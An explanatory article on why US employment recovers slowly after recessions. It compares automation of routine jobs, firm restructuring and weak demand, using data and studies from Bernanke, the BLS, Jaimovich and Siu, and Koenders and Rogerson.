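# Why job growth stays weak after a financial crisis: automation, business restructuring or weak demand

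## What a jobless recovery is and what has to be explained

A jobless recovery is a period after a recession in which output grows but employment keeps falling or barely rises. The United States had three, after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. Economists disagree about the cause. Some blame machines and software that replaced workers, some point to firms that used the slump to cut staff they didn't need, and others hold that spending and credit stayed too weak for firms to need more people.

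The puzzle was plainest in the autumn of 2009. In *On the Outlook for the Economy and Policy*, a speech given as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2009) reported that output had grown at an annual rate of about 3.5% in the third quarter, after four quarters of decline. Output per hour of work had risen at a rate of about 5.5% since the start of the year, well above its long-run average. Yet payrolls were still shrinking by some 220,000 jobs a month, and unemployment had passed 10%. The recession had ended in June, but payrolls fell by another 1.2 million before reaching bottom in February 2010, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment during the 2007–2009 recession* (2011). The Bureau's *The Recession of 2007–2009* (2012) puts the number of jobs at that point at 129 million, down from 138 million at the peak in January 2008.

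### Dating recessions and counting jobs

Saying that output recovered but jobs did not requires a date for the start of the recovery. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets that date. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and the trough as the month in which activity reaches its low point and begins a sustained rise. These definitions concern the direction of activity rather than its level, so a recovery starts when conditions are at their worst. The committee weighs employment along with personal income, consumer spending, sales and industrial production. Based on the other indicators, it dated the 2009 trough to June, eight months before payrolls reached their low.

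In the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s, which the NBER also dated by broad economic activity, employment began to rise within months of the trough. That lag has since grown. Dating recessions by jobs alone would extend the one that began in December 2007 to February 2010, so a sceptic could call the jobless recovery an artefact of dating, but this would not explain why the lag grew.

Two of the three measures of employment used in the debate are payroll employment and employment per head of population. Payroll employment is a count of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* gives its monthly sample as about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. It counts a person with two jobs twice and excludes the self-employed and most farm workers. Employment per head of population is the share of civilians aged 16 and over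 who have work. It comes from a separate survey of about 60,000 households, which counts people instead of jobs. The household survey is much noisier, so a monthly change in employment has to reach about 600,000 to be statistically significant, compared with 136,000 in the payroll survey.

The unemployment rate, also from the household survey, is the share of the labour force that has no job, is available for work and has looked for it in the past four weeks. Anyone who stops looking is no longer counted, which matters in a long slump. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in early 2010 that the labour force had shrunk by about 700,000 since December 2007, although population growth should have added 2.9 million. The unemployment rate peaked in October 2009, but payrolls kept falling until February 2010.

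After the 2001 recession, the two surveys even disagreed about whether jobs were rising or falling. In his speech *The Jobless Recovery*, Bernanke (2003) reported that payrolls fell by almost 1.2 million between November 2001 and September 2003, while the household survey, adjusted to the same definition, showed a gain of more than 600,000. He trusted the payroll count somewhat more, because its sample was larger and because the Census Bureau had probably overestimated immigration, which would inflate the household totals. Even the household survey's gain comes to only about 30,000 jobs a month, compared with the around 150,000 Bernanke estimated were needed to hold unemployment steady.

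### How long employment took to turn

Jaimovich and Siu (2012), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, measured the delay for six recessions, which they name by the year of the trough. They smoothed monthly employment per head to remove short-lived movements, then counted the months from each trough. They left out the 1980 recession because another began in 1981, too soon for a recovery to show.

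| Trough | Months until employment stops falling | Months until employment is back at its trough level | Months until employment recovers half its loss | Months until output stops falling | Months until output recovers half its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 6 | 16 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 10 | 23 | 0 | 10 |
| 1982 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 1991 | 17 | 31 | 38 | 0 | 9 |
| 2001 | 23 | 55 | never | 0 | 3 |
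| 2009 | 23 | 76 | not by the end of 2017 | 0 | 15 |

Employment took four months on average to start rising after the three early troughs and 21 months after the three later ones. Output started rising at once every time, but those zeros are not very informative because the NBER relies heavily on output and income when it picks the trough. The last column, which is more useful, shows that output took about seven months on average to recover half its loss in the early episodes and nine in the later ones, so Jaimovich and Siu conclude that output recoveries hardly slowed.

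That conclusion is open to question because the measure depends on how much output was lost. The 2001 recession was shallow, so even a slow expansion could make up half the loss in three months. The Economic Policy Institute compared growth rates instead. By its figures, output grew fast enough to create jobs quickly in the 1980s recovery, but not after the 1990–91 and 2001 recessions. The timing table shows that employment lagged behind output, but it doesn't show whether output grew as fast as it used to, which is one of the main points in dispute.

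The exact delay also depends on the series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sizing up the 2007–09 recession* (2010) used employment per head without smoothing and found lows 3, 4, 9, 22 and 6 months after the troughs of 1975, 1982, 1991, 2001 and 2009. The 2009 delay is much shorter than the 23 months in the table, probably because the ratio stayed near its low for so long. It fell to 58.2% in December 2009, rose slightly, and was back at 58.2% in November 2010, 17 months into the recovery. Smoothing would place the turn near the end of such a stretch.

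Employment also took longer to regain its earlier peak after the three recessions between 1990 and 2009 than after earlier ones. The Economic Policy Institute found that after the seven recessions between 1948 and 1980, the recovery in employment took a little over nine months on average and never more than a year. It took 23 months after the 1990–91 recession and 39 months after the 2001 recession. After the recession that ended in June 2009, payrolls did not pass their old peak until May 2014, 59 months later.

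Part of this change may have little to do with how firms behave in slumps. Women were moving into paid work in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, and in the recessions of 1974–75, 1981–82 and 1990–91 the share of women with jobs fell by less than one percentage point, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It fell by 2.0 points around the 2001 recession and by 3.2 points around the 2007–09 recession. The rise in women's employment would have helped total employment recover sooner after the early recessions. But it cannot explain the whole change, because the 1991 recovery was already slow even though women's employment ratio kept rising until April 2000.

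The presence of a financial crisis also does not separate slow recoveries from fast ones. The 2001 recession lasted eight months, output dipped only modestly and there was no banking panic, yet employment per head took as long to start recovering as it did after the panic of 2008. An explanation based only on damaged banks would have to treat 2001 as a separate case.

### Output, hours and productivity

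All sides have to respect one identity. Output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, and output per hour is labour productivity. For small changes this gives:

growth in output = growth in labour productivity + growth in hours

In the second quarter of 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put output growth at an annual rate of 1.7%, made up of 1.4% from productivity and 0.3% from hours. Total hours are in turn the number of workers multiplied by the average hours each of them works, so:

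growth in employment = growth in output − growth in labour productivity − growth in average hours

Employment therefore falls whenever productivity and average hours together grow faster than output, even if output is rising. If output grows and total hours worked do not, productivity must have risen, which is why Bernanke called a jobless recovery "essentially by definition" a period of productivity growth.

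If output grows by 3% over a year and total hours worked stay the same, measured productivity rises by 3%, whatever happened inside firms. Suppose a company with 100 workers used to make 100 units a day and now makes 103 with the same headcount and hours. This could have happened in at least three ways, all of which would produce the same productivity statistics. The company may have bought software that does the work of three clerks, cut their jobs and hired three people to handle the extra orders. It may have replaced three people who contributed almost nothing with three who did a full share of the work. Or it may have kept everyone and pressed them to work 3% harder, which is easier when one worker in ten is looking for a job.

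The first year after the 2009 trough came close to this example. Indexes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2014 imply that between the second quarters of 2009 and 2010, business output rose by 3.1%, total hours worked fell by 0.3% and productivity rose by 3.5%. Total hours changed little because firms lengthened the average work week by 1.1% while the number of workers fell by 1.4%.

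Rising productivity and flat employment are not enough to identify the cause of a jobless recovery. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that labour productivity reflects "the joint effects of many influences", including technology, the organisation of production, managerial skill and the effort of the workforce.

More refined statistics help only partly. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for. The handbook pages on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* give the link between the two measures:

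growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour + labour's share of costs × growth in labour composition

Labour composition adjusts for the age, sex, education and type of employment of the people at work. In a slump, the formula does a poor job of separating the contribution of machines from that of people. Capital per hour rises when a firm buys equipment, but also when it dismisses workers and keeps its old equipment. The composition adjustment accounts for less educated staff leaving. But when the less productive of two workers with the same age and degree leaves, the resulting gain is counted in TFP, along with gains from new technology. TFP also includes the effect of extra effort, since the agency measures hours and not how hard people work.

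Inferring the cause of a jobless recovery from the identity is also a mistake. The Economic Policy Institute concluded from it that the cause is simply output growth that is too slow, but someone who blames automation could do the same subtraction and conclude that productivity growth is too fast. The identity cannot settle which explanation is right, or show whether one term affects another. If firms stretch their existing staff because they do not trust a rise in sales to last, then weak demand is itself a source of the productivity growth.

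### Three explanations and where they part

According to the automation explanation, machines and software took over routine work, such as clerical and machine-operating jobs. Firms made most of the switch during recessions, so they no longer needed people for those tasks when demand recovered. This fits Jaimovich and Siu's finding that the slow recoveries were concentrated in routine occupations.

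According to the restructuring explanation, firms let their organisations grow larger than they need during a boom. A slump then forces them to cut back, whether or not they adopt new technology. When orders return, the leaner firms can meet them for some time before they have to hire.

According to the weak-demand explanation, households with heavy debts spend less and banks lend less, so sales grow too slowly for businesses to justify hiring. If it is right, jobs will return once spending grows fast enough.

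These accounts can all be true of the same recovery, or even of the same firm. In 2003 Bernanke offered a mixed explanation in which companies had bought a great deal of high-technology equipment in the late 1990s, managers had only gradually learned how to reorganise work around it, and demand was growing too slowly to absorb the extra capacity. How much each factor contributes still matters for policy. If demand is the main problem, more public spending or lower interest rates should bring the jobs back. If workers' skills no longer match the jobs on offer, the economy has less slack than it appears to from the unemployment figures, and the same stimulus could cause inflation sooner.

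In their simplest forms, the explanations lead to different expectations on four points.

| What to look at | Automation | Restructuring | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity after the first surge | Keeps growing fast as the technology spreads | Stays at a higher level, then grows at its old pace | Slows once sales pick up and firms hire again |
| Adoption of technology in the slump | Speeds up where jobs disappear | Need not change | Slows, because firms cut investment |
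| Other rich countries | Similar pattern wherever firms can buy the same machines | Stronger where dismissing staff is cheap | Stronger where debt and bank losses were worst |
| The lost jobs | Routine jobs stay away even in a strong economy | Jobs return late, with fewer workers per unit of output | Jobs return when spending does |

Evidence on technology adoption is probably the least decisive of these. Low investment during a recession does not rule out automation, because firms may have installed the equipment years earlier and cut the jobs only when sales fell, as in Bernanke's account of 2001.

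The weak hiring of 2022–2026 provides another test because no banking crisis came before it, so a credit collapse cannot explain it. Possible explanations include artificial intelligence, the reversal of pandemic over-hiring, and weak demand from causes unrelated to banks.

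## The case for automation: routine jobs disappear in recessions and do not return

In late 2011, more than two years after the recession ended, US unemployment was still above 9%. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had just published a short e-book, *Race Against the Machine*, in which they argued that computers were partly to blame. They thought most economists had dismissed this idea too quickly, and several economists responded over the next two years.

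### The argument of *Race Against the Machine*

Brynjolfsson and McAfee began with tasks that computers had only just become able to do. In an excerpt printed with WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), they recalled that in 2004 two economists had named driving in traffic as work computers could not easily take over. Six years later, Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered more than 140,000 miles with only minor help from the person at the wheel. Another example was software for searching legal documents, which by one estimate let one lawyer do the work of 500.

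They attributed the suddenness of these advances to exponential growth in computing power. If that power doubles every 18 months from 1958, when the US government first counted information technology as a category of business investment, the 32nd doubling comes in 2006. Each further doubling adds as much power as all the earlier ones combined. Skills and organisations change far more slowly, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that the economy was in "the early throes of a Great Restructuring" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2011). They meant a change in the whole economy, not the staff cuts in overgrown firms that the restructuring explanation describes.

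Brynjolfsson and McAfee's main statistical evidence was a chart of productivity and employment, which MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013) describes. The two lines rose together for decades after the Second World War, but after 2000 productivity kept rising while employment weakened. The pair called this the "great decoupling". The gap opened well before the financial crisis, which supports their case, but the chart alone cannot identify the cause.

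MIT Sloan Management Review's *How the Digital Revolution is Affecting Employment* quotes them as accepting that the business cycle and offshoring (moving work to other countries) also mattered. They complained that the acceleration of technology had received so little attention. They also thought that technology could itself weaken demand. In a passage reproduced on the economics website Econlib, they suggest that highly skilled workers may save their extra income or take more time off, while people who lose their jobs drop out of the labour force. Total spending and output could then fall. If they are right, automation causes some of the weak demand cited in the rival explanation, which makes the effects of the two even harder to measure separately.

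Parramore (2013), in *Obsolete Humans?*, objected that a financial crash had caused the unemployment and that policymakers had made it worse by doing too little to support demand. Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, told MIT Technology Review that technology was unlikely to have changed so many industries quickly enough to explain the job figures. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT who had studied how computers took over clerical and production work, agreed that something had changed around 2000 but saw little evidence linking it to computers. He also doubted that productivity had grown as strongly as the chart suggested. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Race Against The Machine* compares the MIT book with *The Great Stagnation*, in which the economist Tyler Cowen argued that too little innovation had left the economy without new industries to hire people.

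Autor's objection distinguishes the mix of jobs from their number. Computers could move people out of middle-wage jobs and into higher- and lower-wage ones without reducing total employment. If automation is to explain a jobless recovery, there must be a reason why total employment falls and keeps falling for a year or more after output begins to recover. Jaimovich and Siu made the most detailed attempt to provide that reason.

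### Routine jobs and job polarisation

A routine occupation consists mostly of tasks that follow well-defined procedures. Skilled jobs, such as mechanic or bookkeeper, can count as routine. Jaimovich and Siu sort all occupations outside farming into four groups by whether the work is mainly mental or physical and whether it is routine.

| Group | Examples | Usual place in the pay scale |
|---|---|---|
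| Non-routine cognitive | Managers, physicians, programmers | High |
| Routine cognitive | Secretaries, bank tellers, retail salespeople | Middle |
| Routine manual | Machine operators, mechanics, assemblers | Middle |
| Non-routine manual | Janitors, bartenders, home care aides | Low |

Together, the two routine groups made up about 56% of employment in 1982 and 42% in 2017. This shift towards high-wage and low-wage work is called job polarisation. In *Jobless Recoveries*, a report for a general audience, Siu and Jaimovich (2015) link it to particular machines. General Motors installed its first spot-welding robots in Lordstown, Ohio, in 1969 and automated more than 90% of body welding there. Word processors later replaced typing pools, and cash machines took over work from bank tellers. Over the 20 years before the report, the number of office and administrative workers fell by 10% while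 the working-age population grew by 25%.

The routine share of employment was already falling in the late 1960s, but only because other kinds of work were growing. Routine employment per head stayed roughly level until the late 1980s, then fell by 29 log points, or about 25%, between 1990 and 2017. About eight fewer of every 100 adults held a routine job in 2017 than in 1990.

The classification is broad. It counts all transport work as routine, for example, although experts in 2004 thought computers could not drive trucks. To check that this breadth does not explain their results, Jaimovich and Siu also use a narrower index that leaves out transport workers, construction workers and mechanics. The losses still come in the same steps. Jaimovich and Siu also cite Gaggl and Kaufmann, who sorted occupations only by how their employment changed over time and found almost the same two groups.

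### Why steady progress can destroy jobs in bursts

Rabensteiner (2025) notes in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine Biased Technological Change In Western Europe* that economists since Joseph Schumpeter have suggested that technical change comes in cycles. One reason is that reorganising a business costs less when it has few sales to lose. Routine jobs may therefore disappear in bursts rather than gradually, even though computers improve every year.

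Suppose an insurer could save $5 million by replacing part of its claims office with software, but the office would work at half speed for three months during the change. In a boom, the disruption would cost $8 million in lost business, so the insurer waits. In a slump, it would cost only $3 million, so the insurer goes ahead. As the software improves a little each year, more firms would profit from the change in a slump but not yet in a boom, so many of them make it at once when the next recession comes.

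Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2018), in *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?*, built this idea into a model of economic growth. Workers in the model also choose slumps to learn new skills, because they give up less income then. The calibrated model matched both the long decline in routine employment and its sharp drop in the 2007–09 recession. It also implied that the routine share of employment would have reached its observed level by 2012 even without that recession, and so that the recession only brought the job losses forward by a few years.

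Recessions can also eliminate routine jobs without firms buying anything during the slump. *The changing nature of business cycles* (Jaimovich, 2015) describes a model in which a job survives as long as the worker and the employer gain more together than they would apart. Routine-biased technological change gradually shrinks that gain in routine jobs. A recession shrinks it further, so jobs that would have ended within a few years end immediately. When output recovers, employers have no reason to create those jobs again. The workers who lost them have to look for a different kind of work, which takes longer, so total employment lags behind output. Jaimovich and Siu included a model of this kind in the first version of their paper, *The Trend is the Cycle*, but the later version relies on data alone.

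Automation's effect on jobs may also depend on whether a firm's sales are growing. A warehouse with robots from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, could handle up to four times as many orders as one without them. Yet Kiva's chief executive told MIT Technology Review that the robots had probably put few people out of work, because many of the company's customers were online retailers growing too fast to hire enough staff. A firm with flat sales could use the same robots to cut its workforce, so automation and weak demand may reinforce each other.

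These models show that steady technological progress could produce sudden job losses, but not that it did. Job vacancies offer some evidence on whether firms adopted technology faster in the slump.

### When the routine jobs went

Jaimovich and Siu find that 88% of the fall in routine employment after 1990 (92% in an early version of the paper) happened during the three recessions or in the six months before or after each one. These windows cover about 70 months, or roughly a fifth of the period.

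Routine employment per head fell by 3.5% between its 1990 peak and the 1991 trough, and by another 1.8% in the two years after. It then recovered slightly and levelled off. It fell by 6.2% in the two years around the 2001 trough, levelled off again, and fell by 11.3% in the two years around the 2009 trough. At the end of 2017, after more than eight years of economic growth, it was still 3.9% below its June 2009 level.

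The authors also calculated how much of the total job loss in each recession came from routine occupations.

| Trough | Routine share of jobs lost in the recession | Routine employment per head afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 97% | Begins to recover within 7 months |
| 1975 | 97% | Begins to recover within 7 months |
| 1982 | 145% | Begins to recover within 7 months |
| 1991 | 89% | Falls another 1.8% in two years |
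| 2001 | 91% | Falls another 2.8% in two years |
| 2009 | 94% | Falls another 2.3% in two years |

The 1982 figure exceeds 100% because non-routine employment grew during that recession and offset part of the loss. Routine jobs made up only about 58% of employment in the early period and 51% in the later one, so they accounted for far more than their share of the losses in all six recessions. Non-routine employment hardly fell in most of them. Around the 1991 recession, for example, it fell by 0.4% and began to recover as soon as output did.

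### Giving routine jobs their old recovery

Jaimovich and Siu next ask what would have happened to total employment if routine jobs had recovered as they used to. They construct the answer in four steps:

1. They follow routine employment per head for 24 months after the troughs of 1970, 1975 and 1982, and average the three paths. On average, employment stops falling after 5 months and passes its trough level after 11.
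2. They rescale this path for each later recovery so that it falls as far in the first five months as routine employment really fell. This means enlarging the movement for 2009 and shrinking it for 1991 and 2001.
3. For 2009, they return to the original average from the twelfth month onwards, because the enlarged path would produce an unrealistically strong rebound. For 1991 and 2001, they keep the smaller scale throughout.
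4. They add the result to the actual figures for non-routine employment.

| Trough | Months until employment turns up: actual | With the old routine recovery | Months until employment regains its trough level: actual | With the old routine recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 17 | 5 | 31 | within 10 |
| 2001 | 23 | 5 | 55 | within 10 |
| 2009 | 23 | 7 | 76 | 18 |

On these figures, none of the three recoveries would have been jobless. If non-routine jobs instead follow their old recovery path and routine jobs follow their actual one, total employment does not clearly rise above its trough in any of the three recoveries.

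The method makes routine employment turn up after five months, so the upturn in the total after five to seven months is unsurprising. The exercise does show, however, that routine jobs were numerous enough to determine total employment, which was not obvious in advance because they made up only half of it.

A more serious difficulty is that the old recovery path is based partly on the 1980s, when output grew faster than in later recoveries, according to the Economic Policy Institute's figures. Routine jobs respond most to a fall in sales, so slow sales growth would also delay their return. The counterfactual removes that delay along with any effect of automation, so it cannot separate the two. Jaimovich and Siu answer that output recoveries hardly slowed, but this depends on their disputed measure.

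Automation also does not fully explain the weak employment around 2009. Non-routine employment fell by 1.1% in the ten months before the trough and another 1.8% in the sixteen months after it. Computers were not yet taking over most of these jobs, so their decline fits weak demand better. The authors accept that routine occupations do not account for all of the weakness after that recession.

### Factories, schooling and the states

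Routine jobs are common in manufacturing, but they have declined in other industries too. Jaimovich and Siu find that manufacturing accounts for 37% of the fall in routine employment since 1990. Outside manufacturing, routine employment per head still fell by 22 log points, or about 20%. They also repeat the counterfactual with manufacturing in place of routine occupations. After the 1991 recession, total employment would have regained its trough level in 23 months, compared with 31 in reality and an average of 10 after the early recessions. After the 2001 and 2009 recessions, it would still have been below that level two years into the recovery. Construction accounts for only 6% of the routine losses and has almost no effect on when employment recovers.

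Education does not explain the pattern either. Among people whose schooling ended with high school, routine employment per head fell by 3.6%, 4.0% and 13.2% in the three later recessions, while non-routine employment fell by less than 1% each time. Two years into the recoveries, their routine employment was on average another 1.5% lower. Among people who attended college without completing a degree, employment per head since 1990 has risen by 24% in non-routine jobs and fallen by 7% in routine ones. A general loss of demand for less educated workers would not divide occupations so sharply.

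The paper also compares 34 states that had a recession around 1982 with 35 that had one around 2009. After the 1982 recessions, employment per head in the median state grew over two years by 156% of what it had lost. After the 2009 recessions, it fell by a further 25% of the loss, and only eight states saw any gain. If routine jobs had recovered after 2009 as they did after 1982, the median state would have regained 128% of its losses.

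This state exercise has the same weakness as the national one, because the 1982 path reflects the strong growth of the 1980s. Jaimovich reports a better test, which compares states within the same recovery. States with a larger share of routine jobs lost more employment in both recessions. They recovered more strongly in the year after the 1982 recession but more weakly after 2009. The comparison adjusts for the size of each state's goods-producing industries and the share of its people with little education.

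A nationwide shortage of demand would slow hiring in all states, so it cannot easily explain why the relationship reversed, although a shortage that was worst in states with many routine jobs could. Jaimovich mentions no adjustment for household debt or house prices, which fell much further in some states than in others. Still, the comparison is stronger evidence for automation than the counterfactual is. Jaimovich and Siu also report a similar finding by Burger and Schwartz (2018), who studied more state recessions and found that a jobless recovery was more likely where the routine share had been falling faster beforehand.

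### Other reasons for routine jobs to disappear

Occupational data show which kinds of jobs were lost, but not why. In 1970 and 1975, routine occupations suffered 97% of the losses, a higher share than in any of the three later recessions, but the jobs came back. American recessions have therefore long hit routine work hardest, probably because factories, building sites and shops depend so much on the business cycle. Automation is needed to explain only why the jobs stopped coming back, since nothing else about the pattern is new.

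Jaimovich and Siu base their answer on timing. Routine employment began its long decline around 1990, when jobless recoveries also began. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on three recessions before the change and three after. Any other change around 1990 that made employers slower to rehire would fit the national figures equally well.

Foote and Ryan are more sceptical in *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*. They find that recessions hit workers of different skill levels at much the same time, and that even highly skilled workers suffered, especially in the last two downturns. They also find no evidence that polarisation caused the drop in the rate at which people found jobs. This bears on the model Jaimovich describes, in which jobless recoveries happen because former routine workers take longer to find work. Jaimovich maintains that the model is consistent with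 data on how people move between work and unemployment.

Foreign competition is another possible cause. Chinese imports competed with goods made by American machine operators and assemblers, and companies moved clerical work such as transcription abroad. Counts of jobs by occupation don't show whether a clerk's job moved to India or was taken over by a computer. *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle* (2014), a later version of Foote and Ryan's paper, lists outsourcing to low-wage countries alongside automation as a typical cause of middle-skill job losses.

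But imports cannot explain most of the pattern. Even if they had caused every loss of routine factory work, 63% of the fall in routine employment would remain unexplained. The first jobless recovery also came a decade before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Restoring manufacturing's old path makes the most difference after 1991, partly because manufacturing was then a larger share of employment. If Chinese goods were the main reason for slow recoveries, it should make the most difference after 2001, when imports were growing fast. These calculations understate the effect of imports because they leave out the suppliers and shops that lose business when a factory closes. Imports may well have deepened the losses of the 2000s without being the general cause of jobless recoveries.

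Offshoring is harder to rule out. Jaimovich and Siu rely on earlier research that attributes polarisation mainly to technology. They also point out that most of the decline in routine work took place within industries, not because industries with many routine jobs shrank. This is good evidence against imports, which tend to shrink the industries they compete with, but not against offshoring. An insurer that moves its claims office abroad employs fewer American clerks but remains part of the American insurance industry, just as it would if it had replaced the clerks with software.

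## The case for restructuring: firms overgrow in booms and cut in slumps

An insurer might also shrink its claims office without buying software or moving the work abroad, because the office had more people than it needed. According to the restructuring explanation, slumps force firms to make such cuts, and the leaner firms can then meet new orders for a while without hiring.

Many economists doubt this account because a firm that wants to make money should not keep paying people who contribute nothing. The account therefore has to explain why surplus workers build up and why firms wait until a slump to cut them.

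### How surplus staff build up

Caves and Krepps (1993), in *Fat*, looked for surplus staff among American manufacturers' nonproduction workers, who are roughly the white-collar employees. A plant manager can count what a machine operator makes, but office staff mostly work in teams, and nobody can tell how much revenue each of their memos brings in. Executives also like to have assistants, and department heads gain when their departments grow. Departments create work for each other, as when one asks for a new kind of report and another hires people to write it. A very profitable firm can keep the resulting surplus staff for years.

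If such slack exists, pressure on profits should remove it even where output stays the same. Caves and Krepps compared changes in white-collar employment across industries over four intervals between 1967 and 1986, allowing for changes in output and relative pay. Over the whole period, neither imports nor takeovers had a clear effect. From 1982 to 1986, however, a five-percentage-point rise in the import share of an industry's supply went with a 1% to 4% fall in white-collar employment. Takeovers by companies from unrelated industries also went with staff cuts in those years. The takeover estimate implies a 12% fall in white-collar employment when 5% of an industry's assets change hands, which Caves and Krepps consider too large to be credible.

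They also studied how share prices reacted to 513 announcements of job cuts between 1987 and 1991. Such announcements are usually bad news about sales, and the average company lost 1.65% of its value over three trading days. The average loss was 0.73% when the cuts included white-collar staff and 2.03% when they did not. The estimates imply that, among companies with high overheads, white-collar layoffs raised the share price when the company was dismissing between about 2% and 21% of its workforce.

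Shareholders apparently believed that some office workers cost more than they contributed. But shareholders could have been wrong, or could have expected computers to do the work. Caves and Krepps accept that they cannot rule out explanations in which firms had no slack, and their evidence concerns imports and takeovers rather than recessions.

Surplus managers cannot account for most of the jobs lost in the early 1990s. Caves and Krepps cite government figures in which managers, professionals and clerical staff made up about 65% of the rise in unemployment in the year to August 1990. But Jaimovich and Siu found that non-routine employment, which includes managers, fell by only 0.4% around the 1991 recession. If overstaffing caused that jobless recovery, most of the surplus must have been in clerical, sales and production jobs, which the automation explanation also covers.

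### Why firms wait for a slump

In *Organizational Dynamics Over the Business Cycle*, Koenders and Rogerson (2005) built a model in which firms know they have surplus staff but put off dealing with them. The paper appeared in *Productivity, Labor, and the Business Cycle*, a volume of conference papers from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

In the model, an organisation starts out small and efficient. If demand for its product takes off, it switches to large-scale production and picks up duplicated or unnecessary tasks on the way. Its manager can either concentrate on production or spend time reorganising, and the number of workers it needs depends on that choice:

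- While the manager concentrates on production: a × output + φ
- While the manager reorganises: (1 + η) × a × output + φ
- After a successful reorganisation: a × output

Here a is the labour needed for each unit, φ is the surplus staff, and η is the efficiency lost while the manager's attention is elsewhere. Each attempt to reorganise succeeds only with some probability, so the process can take many periods.

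Suppose φ is ten workers and η is 5%. When orders require 100 productive workers, reorganising ties up five more while it lasts. When orders require 140, it ties up seven. In both cases it eventually saves ten workers. Reorganising therefore ties up more workers in a boom but saves no more, and Koenders and Rogerson prove that the organisation postpones it when demand is above a certain level and goes ahead when demand is below it. An insurer that waits for a slump to install software reasons the same way, but the organisation in this model doesn't have to buy anything.

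As an expansion goes on, more organisations grow large and put off reorganising. In the paper's numerical example, a large organisation employs 110 people before it reorganises and 100 afterwards, and has a 5% chance of reorganising successfully in each period. Rising demand adds a tenth of a job per organisation per period. These settings imply that job cuts exceed new jobs for about 8 periods if 30% of organisations have surplus staff when the recovery begins, and for about 14 periods if 40% do.

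The delay arises only because reorganising is slow. If every attempt to reorganise succeeded immediately, employment would drop sharply in the first period and rise afterwards. Overstaffing alone would therefore explain a deep fall in employment but not a jobless recovery.

The weakest point of the example is that firms shed workers throughout the recovery. Robert Shimer, another contributor to the volume, attributed the slow job growth after 2001 to low hiring, not to a high rate of layoffs and other departures. Koenders and Rogerson reply that a firm with too many workers may not replace those who leave, especially if it expects to need the rest later. This is plausible, but a firm that is unsure of its sales would also leave those jobs unfilled.

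The model also treats wages and interest rates as fixed and does not explain why other employers do not hire the workers who are laid off. Koenders and Rogerson suggest that the firms reorganising may be the ones that would otherwise hire most. Fernando Alvarez, who commented on the paper, let wages and interest rates adjust and still found that firms reorganise when demand is low, provided that changes in demand tend to last.

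For *Why Firms Lay Off Workers Instead of Cutting Wages*, Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues (2025) surveyed private firms in Denmark in the summer of 2021 about what they had done in 2020, and based their results on 3,013 of them. Only 41% gave lower sales and financial difficulties as a reason for layoffs. The others mentioned reorganisation, efficiency, or employees who performed poorly or earned too much for what they produced. Even without the crisis, 24% said, all the layoffs would have happened within two years, and more than half said at least 30% of them would have. Restructuring costs a firm less in a crisis, and staff are more likely to accept layoffs as fair.

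Employers also valued being able to choose who left, which a general pay cut does not allow. According to a newer abstract by Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues, 73% of firms that laid off workers agreed that lower pay would not have saved the jobs.

These answers fit the theory well, but many of the firms were not in a slump. Only 845 of them reported a fall in revenue in 2020, and average revenue grew by 3.5%, so a large number had no financial difficulties to mention. The survey also missed companies that had closed before May 2021, which were probably the ones most likely to have cut jobs because of weak sales. And if firms only bring layoffs forward, they have fewer to make later. This would deepen the fall in employment during a recession, but it doesn't explain why employment keeps falling once output is growing again.

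### Long expansions and the recovery of 1970

Koenders and Rogerson's model implies that jobs return more slowly after a long expansion. The recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 both followed unusually long expansions, but so did the recession of 1969–70, and the recovery that began in 1970 is not usually counted as jobless. In the raw payroll figures, that recovery looks roughly average.

Koenders and Rogerson argue that the raw figures are misleading because employment grew much faster in the 1960s and 1970s, when the baby boomers and more women were entering the labour force. It rose by 27% in the 1960s and 24% in the 1970s, compared with 17% in the 1990s. Employment could therefore rise after 1970 and still fall further below its trend. They removed the trend from both employment and output, then measured how long employment took to turn up after output did. They also counted how long output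 had already been below trend by then, since firms would have started to reorganise before the recession ended.

| Trough | Quarters with output below trend before the trough | Quarters from trough until employment turned up | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1958 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1961 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1970 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 1975 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1982 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1991 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2001 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

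The lag in 1970 was three quarters from the trough, which is longer than in the other early recoveries but only about half as long as in the two later ones. 1970 matches 1991 only when the length of the recession is added to the lag. Koenders and Rogerson admit that their starting point is ad hoc. It also makes the 1982 recovery look slow, even though the expansion before that recession had lasted only a year, so the measure partly reflects the length of the recession.

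Removing the trend also changes the question from whether employment fell or barely rose to whether it grew more slowly than usual. Jaimovich and Siu account for population growth without a statistical trend by using employment per head. They find a delay of 6 months after 1970, slightly longer than in 1975 and 1982 but much shorter than the 17 to 23 months of the later recoveries. The length of the expansion may have had some effect in 1970, but it probably does not explain most of the change since.

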